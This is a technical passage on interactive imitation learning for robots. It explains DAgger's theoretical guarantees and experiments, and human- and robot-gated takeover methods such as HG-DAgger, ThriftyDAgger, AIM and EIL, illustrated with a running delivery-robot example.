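The bound of $uT\varepsilon$ on the learner's extra cost requires a small error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that the learner itself reaches. Cloning controls the error rate only on the driver's states, where the general bound is the much weaker $T^2\varepsilon$. DAgger collects data on the states the learner reaches, but these change every time the engineer retrains the policy.

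Ross and colleagues deal with this by treating the rounds as a problem in *online learning*, where a program repeatedly commits to a choice and only then finds out how good it was. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error rate of a policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$. The program's *regret* is the difference between the average error of the policies it used and the average error of the best single policy, chosen afterwards with all the data in hand. If $\gamma_N$ is an upper limit on the regret after $N$ rounds, then

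$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}+\gamma_N .$$

An algorithm is *no-regret* if $\gamma_N$ goes to zero. Retraining on everything collected so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Each new round then changes the policy less, because it is a smaller share of the total data.

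Without mixing, the left-hand side is the average error of the $N$ policies, each measured on the states it reached itself. At least one policy is no worse than this average, so DAgger produces a policy whose error rate in its own runs is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$.

For the delivery robot, suppose the driver can repair any mistake by losing five decisions, so $u = 5$. Suppose also that after 20 rounds some policy would agree with the driver on all but 0.08% of the collected states, and that the regret is 0.02%. Then at least one of the 20 policies has an error rate of at most 0.08% + 0.02% = 0.1% in its own runs. By the $uT\varepsilon$ bound, that policy loses at most an extra $5 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 5$ decisions per delivery on average, or two and a half seconds.

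The guarantee doesn't fully cover how the method is used in practice. Even with unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds it requires grows in proportion to $uT$, up to logarithmic factors. For the delivery robot $uT$ is 5,000, whereas most experiments use between 3 and 33 rounds. The loss of a deep neural network is not strongly convex, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to deep networks. And $\varepsilon_N$ is small only if a single policy can match the driver in *all* the states that any of the policies reached, including the bad states from the first few rounds.

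Setting $u$ to 5 also leaves out the stairwell. If a fall there loses 500 decisions, the same calculation allows a loss of 500.

### Driving off a cliff to agree with the expert

DAgger's training doesn't use $u$, so a wrong turn at the top of the stairs and a wobble in mid-corridor each count as one disagreement with the driver. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. If the car goes straight over, it disagrees with the expert once and then agrees during the fall, because the expert also chooses to go straight there. If staying on the road is hard to imitate, driving off the cliff may be the policy with the fewest disagreements.

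Their alternative, AggreVaTe, trains on costs. The learner drives until a random moment and tries an action, and then the expert takes over until the end of the run. The action's label is the total cost from that moment on. These costs, $Q^*(s,a)$, also define $u$, so the learner finds out which mistakes the expert could repair.

Measuring the cost of a fall this way requires a fall, but Ross and Bagnell allow the expert to estimate the cost instead. Even a crude estimate ("very expensive") might be enough for a cliff. They also describe a case in which their method fails. If the expert takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, the method trains the learner to take that road too, because it calculates costs as if the expert will do the rest of the driving. A learner too clumsy for the narrow road may fall off, even though it could have managed a longer, safer one.

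### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off the edge. The policy was a linear rule that turned a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

The cloned policy kept falling off the track, and more laps from the expert didn't help, because most of them looked alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never did after 15. With an earlier method that chose at random among many policies, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

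In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone sometimes ended up right against one, where it had no example to follow, and got stuck. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same places in early rounds, but the expert labeled those states and the policies learned to jump. After 20 rounds, they traveled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

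In Mario, letting the expert keep some control after the first round helped slightly. Mario travelled a distance of 3,030 when the expert's share of control was halved each round, compared with 2,980 when the expert controlled the game only in the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this help, much of the early data showed Mario standing in front of the same obstacle. Reducing the expert's share by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

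In a third test, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess to help with the next letter. It read 85.5% of the letters correctly when trained with DAgger and 83.6% with ordinary training. Each decision affected the next much less than in the first two tests, since a wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, so DAgger had less to correct.

### Does interaction itself help?

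In both games, cloning stopped improving even with more demonstrations. But the policies were linear and probably couldn't have matched their experts with any amount of data. The log-loss bound for cloning, $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$, applies when the learner's network can match the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also proves that no interactive method can improve on this bound in general. In the paper's example, which has two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $u = 1$, every method loses at least a constant times $T/n$ after $n$ runs, whether or not it can question the expert.

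This can happen if the two candidate policies differ only when a power cut has put out the gallery lights, which affects one delivery in $n$ and lasts for the whole run. The robot can't cause a power cut by driving badly, so its own runs are no more likely to include one than the driver's are. After $n$ runs of either kind, there is about a 37% chance that the data contain no example of how the driver steers in the dark.

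For an ordinary network that shares its parameters across decisions, the standard bound for DAgger is $uT\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$. If each decision is worth up to one point and $u = 5$, this is five times the bound for cloning. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect DAgger to do better than cloning, though it doesn't show that DAgger would do worse.

Foster and colleagues nevertheless expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem. In one of their examples, each run has two decisions. The expert's rule for the first is too complicated to learn from a few demonstrations, but a good second decision can make up for a bad first one. A clone has to learn the complicated rule, while a learner trained with DAgger can get the first decision wrong and learn the easy correction from only a handful of runs.

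In another of their examples, one state would immediately reveal which of two experts the learner is copying, but neither expert ever goes there. A learner that deliberately visits that state needs very few runs. DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't deliberately explore.

### Counting labels instead of runs

Foster's group counted complete runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied that people label individual states, and that counting states instead changes the answer. In their version of DAgger, the learner completes a run, the expert labels one state picked at random from that run, and the policy updates immediately. They prove that this has a better guarantee than cloning if a label on the learner's state costs much less than $R/u$ times as much as a label in a demonstration. For the delivery robot, with $R = 1{,}000$ and $u = 5$, $R/u$ is 200.

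In four simulated walking and running tasks, each 1,000 decisions long, their method used half as many labels as cloning and performed as well or better. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. The experiments used an expert that the learner's network could represent, as the theorem assumes.

This method needs fewer labels but more runs, because the learner has to act to get each label. At one label per delivery and twenty deliveries a day, the delivery robot would need 50 days to collect 1,000 labels, driving with an unfinished policy the whole time. That may suit someone who wants to save the expert's time, but it could be a bad choice for someone who wants to avoid failures.

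Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, separated the effect of *where* the labels are from the effect of *how many* there are. A simulated arm pushes eleven objects around a small table until it can grasp one of them. The teacher is a trained program that always has the position of every object. The student has to manage with a camera whose view the arm often blocks. They tested each student on 511 new scenes:

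| States with labels | Number of labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's runs only | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Student's runs only | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher's runs only | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after one round of DAgger | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| Both, after two rounds | 84,429 | 89.0% |
| Both, after three rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Labeling the student's states instead of the teacher's, with the same number of labels, raised success by 21 points, while quadrupling the number of labels on the teacher's states raised it by only 12. The first comparison slightly favors DAgger because it doesn't count the labels needed to train an initial student before its states can be labeled. The comparison at 111,555 labels avoids this problem, since DAgger's total includes the original demonstrations, and the gap is still 12 points.

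This doesn't contradict the theorem from Foster's group. The theorem doesn't apply because the student lacks information that the teacher has, so it can't match the teacher exactly. The same is true of most robots that learn from a person or a planner. It also fits the results of Song and colleagues with learners that had only images.

### Interaction and smaller networks

A network can also be too small to match its expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies whether interaction makes up for this. The learner uses a *value function* instead of copying the expert's actions directly. This function estimates the total reward that follows if the robot takes a given action and the expert acts from then on.

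A value function can be much simpler than the policy it belongs to. A driver may have a complicated habit for choosing which side of a pram to pass on, perhaps one that depends on the time of day. A clone has to represent that habit, but a value function only has to represent that passing on either side is fine and driving into the pram is not.

The learner receives no rewards, so it can't measure values directly. The algorithm, OVI, starts with a set of candidate value functions. It runs the learner and asks the expert which actions to take in the states the learner reaches. It then searches for the candidate that scores the expert's actions furthest above the learner's, and makes the learner more likely to choose actions that this candidate scores highly. OVI repeats these steps many times. If the true value function is among the candidates, the learner must be nearly as good as the expert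 once no candidate scores the expert's actions much above the learner's.

Viano and colleagues tested this on four simple simulated control tasks. The expert's network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the network shrank. OVI performed well even with 2 units per layer. Since DAgger is also interactive, interaction alone was not enough to make a small network perform well, and the gain came from combining interaction with value functions.

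They also prove that value functions are not enough without interaction. In some problems with only two decisions per run and two candidate value functions, any method that learns only from recordings needs more demonstrations as the number of states grows. If the driver always passes the pram on the left, a learner that considers both sides equally good may pass on the right, where the recordings don't show what to do next. An interactive learner can ask the expert what to do there.

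### The learner has to go wrong first

DAgger can collect a label for a caught wheel only after the wheel has caught. In the kart game, failures in the early rounds did no harm because the software put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall.

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a small camera drone to dodge trees in a forest. The drone flew forward on a light tether at 1 to 1.5 metres a second, and the policy controlled its sideways speed and direction. When a crash seemed likely, the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing.

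As a result, the data contained few of the worst states, which basic DAgger would have included. Ross and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the region where the pilot lets it fly. Later variants of DAgger make expert takeovers the main source of training data.

After three rounds with about a kilometre of flight, the drone flew roughly 50 metres between failures in a park with scattered trees. In a dense wood it flew about 40 metres, or 27 seconds, between failures. The pilot flew more than 220 metres through the park without hitting a tree, and about 80 metres between failures in the wood. In the park, 29% of the drone's failures involved obstacles outside the camera's narrow view, often a tree that it had just dodged. The drone would need a wider lens or some memory to avoid these failures, even with better labels.

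### Steering a robot that doesn't respond

During those flights, the pilot held a joystick that had no effect on the drone. Choosing left or right was easy, but without feedback the pilot tended to indicate turns that were too sharp, and the learner began to copy them. The pilot's labels also came late when the drone did something unexpected. Ross and colleagues drew a line on the video to show roughly where the pilot's command would have sent the drone, and let the pilot label recordings played at a third of normal speed.

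Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared demonstrations with DAgger by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student trained two policies, both starting with 20 demonstrations given with a game controller. One policy then received 40 more demonstrations, and the other received 40 DAgger runs, which the student labelled with a mouse while watching at half speed. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of trials, and those trained with DAgger in about 40%.

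Five of the students then drove the robot again and tried to reproduce their own commands through the labelling screen. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving forwards and backwards. In a separate simulation, Laskey and colleagues replaced labels with random ones 30% of the time, and DAgger still learned the task. Random mistakes average out with enough data, unlike consistent ones such as always turning too sharply.

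The learner's states can also be harder to learn from than the expert's. Laskey and colleagues simulated a robot that behaves as if it were four times as heavy in one region of its world. The expert never enters that region and would have to steer differently there. A linear policy could copy the expert perfectly on the normal route, but DAgger's early policies strayed into the heavy region, and training on the expert's labels from there moved later policies away from the one that would have worked. The guarantee's $\varepsilon_N$ stayed high because no single linear policy fitted both regions. With more flexible policies on 100 random grid worlds, DAgger did neither better nor worse than learning from plain demonstrations.

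A pilot study with ten people and one task is weak evidence, and better labelling screens might narrow the gap. Still, its result matches what happened to the drone pilot, and both suggest that people should have working controls when they correct a robot.

### Why simulated teachers suit DAgger

A program can label states whether or not its controls work, because it immediately calculates an action for whatever state it receives. DAgger is therefore especially useful when the expert is a program and the learner practices in simulation, where falls do no damage.

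*Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which teaches a robot hand to grasp objects, ran 33,440 simulated worlds at once. Over 33 rounds of DAgger, it collected 70.6 million labelled steps from the teacher's and the student's runs, including the student's failed attempts. A person labelling one step per second would need about nine years of full-time work to label that many. A simulator can also copy a state the student has reached and let the teacher continue from there in a separate run, as *PredActor* does. The student then gets a complete demonstration of the recovery instead of a single corrected action.

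Simulated teachers usually have exact information, which helps them label chaotic states correctly. But the student may be unable to learn to predict labels that depend on facts it can't observe. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends adding sensors in such cases, or training the student to respond in a way that works whatever the missing fact is.

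Another solution is to give the teacher less information. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a student that learned to insert a peg using only camera images. Its teacher worked from a 3D scan of the scene, and the teacher's training treated orientations that look the same as equivalent. The student succeeded in 98% of simulated trials. In an earlier project, the teacher had the exact position and orientation of the objects, and the student succeeded in 55%. The two projects may differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that giving the teacher too much information can make the student less successful.

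An automatic teacher can also give poor guidance in unfamiliar states. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of fast drone flight, the expert program was blind in 3.7% of held-out frames from its own flights, but in 34% of frames from the flights of a DAgger-trained policy. That policy did no better there than the original clone, with commands pointing more than 45 degrees away from the expert's in 24% of frames, compared with the clone's 22%.

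When the teacher and the simulator are both good, the student can make most of its mistakes in simulation, before it runs on a real robot. Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained their student entirely in simulation. On a real arm, it succeeded in 36 of 40 trials and never pushed an object off the work area. Their setup was a table with eleven flat objects of known shape, which is much easier to simulate than a gallery with neighbours, prams and a wet floor.

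## Letting the expert take control before a failure

The drone pilot in the forest could take control when a crash seemed likely, and a supervisor can do the same for the delivery robot before it reaches the stairs. A takeover prevents the failure and produces a recording of a recovery by someone whose commands moved the robot. To train on takeovers, an engineer has to decide whether the person or the robot starts them and which parts of the recording the policy should copy.

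### When the person decides

Under *human gating*, a supervisor watches the robot and chooses when to step in. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy drives until the supervisor thinks it is getting into an unsafe situation. The supervisor then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The engineer adds only the supervisor's actions to the training data and, as in DAgger, retrains the policy after each round.

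When DAgger mixes the expert's actions with the learner's, control can switch between them at every decision. Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels like a delay in the controls to a human driver, who then overcorrects. With HG-DAgger, the expert drives without interruption for the whole recovery and can feel how the car responds.

The HG-DAgger experiments used a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All policies started from behavior cloning on 10,000 labelled moments, and each method then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds as the person's share of control shrank.

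In the test on a real car, the parked cars were simulated and a safety driver was on board. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the clone had one collision and left the road six times. Judging by the collision rates, the DAgger policy and the clone each drove only about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat these results as a reason for more testing rather than as proof.

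The takeovers also contain information about what the supervisor considers dangerous. The policy in HG-DAgger is an ensemble of networks, and its *doubt* measures how much their outputs differ:

$$d(o) = \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C) \rVert_2 ,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs for the observation $o$, so its diagonal holds the variance of each command. Suppose the delivery robot has five networks that control only the steering. In the middle of the gallery they choose 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 degrees, and the doubt is 0.02. In front of an unfamiliar obstacle they choose −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and the doubt is 200.

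A program records the policy's doubt at the start of every takeover. Kelly and colleagues set the risk threshold to the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, because the policies in use then were most like the finished one. In simulation, the finished policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from positions below the threshold and 7.5 when it started from positions above it. A threshold three times as high marked dangerous parts of the road as safe, while one a third as high marked too much of the road as dangerous.

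### When the robot decides

Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to evaluate the policy, but suggested that a finished car could use it to hand control to a more cautious program. In *robot gating*, the robot uses a similar measure to request help during training, so the supervisor can do other work until a request arrives.

ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021) estimates how novel the robot's current state is, using the disagreement within an ensemble, and how likely the robot is to fail from that state. The risk estimate matters because a familiar place can still be dangerous, like the stairwell that the delivery robot passes on every trip. The engineer chooses in advance how often the robot should ask for help.

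Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that disagreement within an ensemble is a poor guide to when a person would step in. In one of their simulated drives, the car in front suddenly turned right and a supervisor would have taken over, but the disagreement gave no warning. In another, disagreement was high on a curve that the policy could already handle.

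Their method, AIM, learns when to ask from earlier takeovers. An expert supervises the first two runs and steps in as under human gating. A network then learns to give every state and action a score, with high scores where the expert would probably intervene:

1. In each state where the expert took over, the expert's action gets a target score of −1.
2. The current policy's action in that state gets a target of +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount.
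3. A further training term pulls each score towards the highest score available in the next state, slightly discounted. High scores therefore spread back to the moments before a likely mistake.

The robot requests help when the score of its next action is in the top 5% of scores from its own past states. It takes control back once its action is close enough to the expert's. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's, so the +1 targets disappear and the scores fall. Without the third rule, success in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

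Cai and colleagues compared the methods in that simulator and in a grid world with doors, with a limit of 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. A step counted toward this limit if the expert was driving or had to watch. The step columns refer to the driving task.

| Method | Who starts the takeover | Steps by the expert | Steps by the learner | Driving success | Grid-world success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
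| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | 2,000 | 0 | 33% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 1,100 | 61% | 20% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 7,500 | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | Robot | 1,900 | 5,800 | 82% | 63% |

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in expert takeover effort and learning efficiency. In the driving results, AIM succeeded in 82% of drives and ThriftyDAgger in 58%, which is consistent with that figure because 82% is about 40% more than 58%. The expert succeeded in 84% of drives.

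The expert in these tests was a trained network, whose attention doesn't lapse and which can always supply an action. The budget also favours robot gating. Watching the HG-DAgger policy for 1,100 steps used up more than half of its budget, while AIM's learner drove 5,800 steps with nobody watching, and a crash in those steps carried no penalty. That is a sensible way to count in a simulator, but when the learner must not fail, as in a gallery with an open stairwell, the unwatched steps are the dangerous ones.

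### The confident machine and the inattentive person

A robot that decides for itself when to ask for help will miss a danger that looks familiar. Five networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, so their disagreement is low. If every recording shows a closed gate across the stairwell, the robot may mistake an open gate for a closed one and head for the stairs without requesting help. AIM depends less on disagreement, but its targets come only from states where an expert has already taken over, so it has to extrapolate to all other states.

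A person can recognise an open gate without ever having seen a robot near one, but only if they are looking. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) say in *Expert Intervention Learning* that human gating, where the person decides when to take over, still requires staying alert but is less of a burden than answering a robot's requests. Requests can arrive at any moment and need an immediate answer, whereas a supervisor who starts the takeover can choose a convenient moment.

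Watching probably gets harder as the robot gets better. Suppose the delivery robot needs rescuing once in ten deliveries, or twice a day, and the supervisor misses 5% of these cases. That makes one accident every ten days. After more training, the robot needs rescuing only once in a hundred deliveries. If the supervisor has grown used to having nothing to do and now misses half of the cases, there is still one accident every ten days.

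An engineer can let either the supervisor or the robot start a takeover. If the supervisor misses 10% of dangers and the robot misses 20%, they would both miss the same danger only 2% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. But their mistakes may be related, because a supervisor who expects the robot to ask for help has less reason to watch it.

### How early a takeover has to begin

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to act. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and react to danger. How much distance that requires depends on the robot's speed $v$, its braking $b$, and the time $t$ between the first visible sign of danger and the moment the brakes engage:

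$$\text{distance} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The time $t$ includes noticing the problem, deciding that it is serious, reaching for the controls, and any delay in the video link. The table assumes braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. Its last column is for a robot that passes 30 centimetres from the edge of the stairs and suddenly turns 20 degrees towards it, which leaves 88 centimetres to the edge along the robot's new path.

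| Time until the brakes engage | Distance rolled at 1.5 m/s | Highest speed that still saves the robot beside the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 second | 2.25 m | 0.7 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 3.75 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 8.25 m | 0.17 m/s |

At its normal speed of 1.5 metres a second, the robot reaches the edge 0.6 seconds after the turn, little more than one decision later. A supervisor who needs a full second to take over can't prevent the fall, however carefully they watch. Either the supervisor has to take over before the turn, when the robot hasn't done anything wrong yet, or the engineer has to slow the robot down or route it further from the edge.

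The right value of $t$ varies with the supervisor and the control desk, so the engineer should measure it. A program can make the robot swerve at random moments during an ordinary hour of supervision in the empty hall and time how long the supervisor takes to respond. The slowest responses matter most, because a supervisor who usually needs one second but takes five seconds once in a hundred times will eventually take five seconds when the robot is beside the stairs.

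### Keeping the whole run

In a typical recording with a takeover, the policy drives well at first, then makes a mistake, and the supervisor takes over. The recording ends with the recovery. The simplest option is to add the whole recording to the demonstrations.

Adding complete recordings of failures and recoveries to the training data can make the policy much worse. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold a towel from 200 demonstrations, and the robot succeeded in 40% of trials. When these recordings were added, success fell to 0%. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to imitate every recorded action, including the ones that caused the failure. Liufu and colleagues also suspect that the policy learned the mistake as a normal step before a correction. That is harder to explain, since their policy receives only the current observation.

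Keeping only the expert's part brought success back to 40%, no better than the demonstrations alone. Towel folding was unusually hard to improve. Across towel folding, pouring water, preparing vegetables and tidying a desk, adding 50 recoveries per task raised average success from 25.0% to 42.5%, and from 20.0% to 37.5% when a person disturbed the robot during the trial. Each task had only 10 trials, so one more success on a task changes these averages by 2.5 points.

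Liufu and colleagues also found a way to use the whole recording. They give each moment a value between 0 and 1, and the policy learns which actions go with which value. Demonstrations and recoveries get 1, and the mistakes before a recovery get 0. If nobody rescued the run, a moment at time $t$ gets

$$v_t = V\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^{3},$$

where $V$ is an estimate of how far the run got. A quarter of the way through, the value is still 42% of $V$, but halfway through it is only 12.5%. The policy can therefore learn from a good approach without copying the fumble at the end. When the robot works on its own, it always receives the value 1 as an input.

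| Training data for folding the towel | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| With whole recovery runs | 0% | Not tested |
| With the expert's part only | 40% | 20% |
| With four times as many recoveries, and failed runs, without values | 20% | 20% |
| The same data with values | 70% | 70% |

The values clearly helped with the larger data set. With the original 50 recoveries per task, training with values averaged 40.0% over the four tasks undisturbed and 30.0% disturbed, slightly below the 42.5% and 37.5% from training on the expert's part alone. Keeping only the expert's part is probably better for a project with few takeovers.

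Operators recorded these recoveries by deliberately putting the robot in trouble and then demonstrating how to get out of it, rather than through live takeovers. The experiment therefore tests how to use recordings of recoveries but doesn't test how well a supervisor collects them.

Su and colleagues used live takeovers for their clothes-folding model and kept only the part the operator controlled. The finished policy averaged 92.5% success at folding shirts, skirts, trousers and towels, with 20 trials of each. A rival model reached 76.3%, but it also differed in its architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed.

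### Counting silence as approval

A policy that copies only recoveries isn't trained to avoid the situations that require them. The delivery robot could drift towards the wall, steer back perfectly, then drift towards it again. Spencer and colleagues prove that HG-DAgger's guarantee covers only how well the policy copies the recoveries, and that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require one.

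They therefore also train on the time when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor lets the robot carry on, its actions must have been good enough, even if the supervisor would have chosen differently. If the supervisor takes over, the last few actions before that must have been bad. Their method, EIL, learns a score $Q(s,a)$ in which lower is better, and the robot always takes the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores to meet three conditions:

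$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le 0 && \text{while the supervisor lets the robot drive,}\\
Q(s,a) &> 0 && \text{just before a takeover,}\\
Q(s,a_E) &< Q(s,a') && \text{during a takeover,}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $a_E$ is the supervisor's action and $a'$ any other action. For example, suppose the supervisor takes over at decision 300 and drives for 20 decisions. The engineer might mark decisions 1 to 295 as good enough and 296 to 299 as bad, and train the robot to copy the rest. Moving the boundary earlier blames more of the robot's driving for the takeover. With this larger set of labels, EIL has a guarantee of the same form as DAgger's for the combined goal of staying in good states and copying the recoveries.

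Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner in a corridor. The car chose among 64 short paths. Because it planned 15 steps ahead, they marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. Behaviour cloning still hit the wall after 1,680 labelled steps, while HG-DAgger learned to avoid it with 223 steps by the expert and EIL with 311. But the HG-DAgger car wove from side to side as if it were always recovering, because its training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Its steering jerkiness measured 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver.

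EIL relies on the supervisor's attention even more than HG-DAgger does. If the supervisor is looking at a phone while the robot rolls past the stairs with 5 centimetres to spare, EIL learns that 5 centimetres is good enough, whereas HG-DAgger learns nothing. An inconsistent supervisor causes a similar problem. In a simulated racing game, the program acting as the expert gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early.

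### Nudging the robot instead of replacing it

A full takeover is clumsy when the robot is touching something. If a person suddenly takes control while the robot is holding a belt under tension, they must first avoid dropping the belt. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) leaves the policy running while the person gently pushes the arm in the right direction. A second policy uses force measurements to learn the difference between the original movement and the corrected one, and the robot adds this difference to the original policy's command.

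The corrections raised the original policy's success rates by over 60% on turning over a book and assembling a belt. They also worked better than training a new policy from scratch or continuing to train the old one. This advantage makes sense when there is little data, since the second policy has to learn only a small change and the original skill stays intact.

The same idea would also work for a delivery robot that always drives slightly too close to the wall. The supervisor could add 2 degrees of steering without stopping the robot. A small correction like this is less useful when the robot is doing entirely the wrong thing, such as pushing against a doorframe when it should back up.

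### Returning to a point before the error

A takeover often starts too late to show how the operator would have avoided the problem. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the system keeps the last five seconds of the robot's positions in memory. When the operator sees a failure coming, they pick a moment from those five seconds, and the robot moves back to its position at that moment. The operator then takes over and finishes the task.

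Their robot has two hands with 20 joints each, and when the operator takes over, the operator's fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's. Without precautions, the robot's hand would jump to match the operator's, and the recording would begin with this useless movement. The screen therefore shows both hands so the operator can line them up first, and the robot then shifts from its old command to the operator's over two seconds. On the delivery robot, a two-second handover would count towards the time $t$ in the stopping distance.

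Zhu and colleagues started with 200 demonstrations per task, then collected two rounds of 50 corrections, testing each policy in 20 trials. In one of the four tasks that allowed takeovers, passing a marker from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 10% to 65% after the first round and to 70% after the second. Success rates reached 100% for picking up the marker, removing its cap and writing a word with it.

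Across these four tasks, policies trained on corrections did better than policies trained on the same number of episodes from demonstrations alone. Corrections compare less favourably per hour of operator time, because 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours to collect and 100 demonstrations took about 2.0. Corrections take longer because the operator has to watch the robot work until it gets something wrong.

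Moving the robot back doesn't undo the changes it has made to its surroundings. Zhu and colleagues couldn't use takeovers for a task in which the robot turns a marker in its fingers, because nobody could restore the marker's earlier position in the hand. A delivery robot that has drifted towards a wall can reverse five seconds along its path, or 7.5 metres at full speed, if nobody is standing behind it. But reversing won't pick up a flowerpot it has tipped over.

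### Turning a few corrections into a rule

These methods all teach the policy what to do in situations close to the recorded ones. A person who sees someone stop a mug from hitting a coffee machine learns a broader rule, to keep mugs away from coffee machines. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) try to teach the robot this kind of rule from a handful of takeovers.

The supervisor takes over as usual and also describes the problem in a sentence. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, picks out the objects involved and follows their positions before and during the takeover. It then writes a small program that calculates a cost:

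$$\text{cost} = \text{gate} \times (\text{correction} + \lambda \cdot \text{task}).$$

The *gate* is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The *correction* measures how badly the robot is breaking the rule, the *task* term lowers the cost when the robot makes progress, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For the delivery robot, the gate might be 1 within two metres of an open stairwell, and the correction might be how far, in centimetres, the robot has intruded into a 50-centimetre margin around the edge.

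The system checks the program against the recordings before using it. The part of the cost that measures the violation must be higher before the takeover than during it, and must rise enough before the takeover to set off an alarm. If the program fails either check, the model revises it. When the alarm goes off while the robot is later working by itself, the original policy, which never changes, proposes several action chunks. The system predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

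Bahety and colleagues collected 5 to 8 corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks and tested every method in 50 runs. Training the policy further on these corrections helped when the objects were in the same positions as during the corrections, but not when their positions or the kitchen changed. The inferred rules helped in all cases. On a real robot, with 3 to 6 corrections for each of three tasks and 20 runs per test condition, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of a task with the inferred rules, compared with 35.1% with the next-best method.

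In a separate test with a coffee mug, success reached 84% after eight corrections. Further training on takeovers reached 28%, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that took the same number of corrections or three times as many. The researchers also tested a rule based on a single correction about hitting the coffee machine's steam handle. They deliberately steered the robot towards the handle in ten new kitchens, and the rule set off the alarm and prevented the collision all ten times.

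The simulated results depend on using the simulator's own physics to predict what each action would do, which a real robot can't do. The rules also cover only positions in space, not forces or hidden properties such as a wet floor. And the robot can choose only among the actions it has generated, so if all of them lead to a fall down the stairs, ranking them correctly won't prevent it.

### What timely takeovers leave out

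A good supervisor keeps the robot out of the states it would most need to recover from. If the supervisor always steps in when the delivery robot is a metre from the stairs, the recordings show how to turn away at one metre but never at 20 centimetres. If the robot later drives alone and doesn't turn away at one metre, it soon reaches a place that no recording covers.

Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert took over and got the best results between the extremes. An expert who intervened at the slightest error kept the learner from reaching varied states and had to do more of the driving, while one who hardly ever intervened gave it too few corrections to learn from. The amount of intervention that is best for learning may not be best for safety, but the supervisor can adjust it to the location, letting the robot get well off course in the empty hall and correcting it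 sooner beside the stairs.

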